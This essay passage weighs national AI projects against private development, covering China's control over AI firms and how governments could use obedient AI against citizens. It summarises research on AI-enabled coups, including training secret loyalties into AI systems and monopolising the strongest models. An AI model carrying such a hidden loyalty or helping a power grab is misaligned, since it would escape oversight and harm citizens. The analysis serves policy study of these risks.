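China's government has more ways to direct private companies and faces fewer legal obstacles. Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public, and the services must uphold "core socialist values". The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support intelligence work. State investors have bought special 1 percent stakes in parts of some technology companies. One such stake, in a main subsidiary of TikTok's owner ByteDance, came with a board seat.

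Officials can influence technical decisions too. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. Training runs failed repeatedly, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips, which delayed the model. The government wanted a stronger domestic chip industry, but its advice temporarily weakened one of the country's best AI developers.

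A Chinese company in Anthropic's position would have had little chance of winning in court. Yet China leaves most frontier development to competing companies. Even a government with few legal limits on its control over developers may prefer to let them compete rather than run them itself.

### Power over citizens

The main objection to state control is that a government could use advanced AI against its own people. Rulers have always needed others to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but their special forces would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Obedient AI could replace many of the soldiers, police and officials who might refuse such an order.

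*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could make a coup possible. Leaders could replace staff with AI that obeys only them, someone could train a secret loyalty into a system that others then use, or a small group could keep the most powerful AI to itself. A national project would make the third easier, because one organisation would hold the best models and could use secrecy rules to hide its work from Congress and the courts.

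Barnett and Scher rate a national project as safer than lightly regulated private development mainly against terrorists and criminals, because fewer people have the models and one authority can impose safeguards. They rate the danger from governments as greater, with the risks of a lasting bad regime and of great-power war both rising from medium to high.

Supporters of state control reply that companies are no more accountable than governments. Citizens can vote out a president, but not the head of OpenAI. Even a company's board may have little power over its chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Davidson and colleagues also warn that company leaders could seize power.

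This is a serious reply, but it supports overseeing companies more than owning them. A company that misuses AI can be prosecuted, and it faces rivals and a government with its own police and army. If the government runs the only project, the same people may control the AI, the army and the investigation into any misuse. Elections and courts still limit them, but a power grab would attack those institutions. The Harrises, who want a national project, accept that existing checks were not designed for superintelligence. They propose a chain of command in which no person or group could use it alone.

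Competition between companies only partly protects against a government's abuse of power. Suppose a government wants help with such an abuse, and each company independently has a 70 percent chance of refusing. A single supplier would refuse 70 percent of the time, but four suppliers would all refuse only about 24 percent of the time. More companies make it easier to find a willing one, although the others would still have powerful AI that citizens, courts and journalists could use to expose the abuse. Under a single state project, no independent company could refuse or provide AI to expose the abuse, so protection would depend on the project's own staff refusing.

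A permanent review agency like the one Rasser proposes would leave several developers in business while giving officials better information about all of them. Restraining the government would require laws that apply whichever model it uses. In April 2024, the House passed a bill to stop police and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it.
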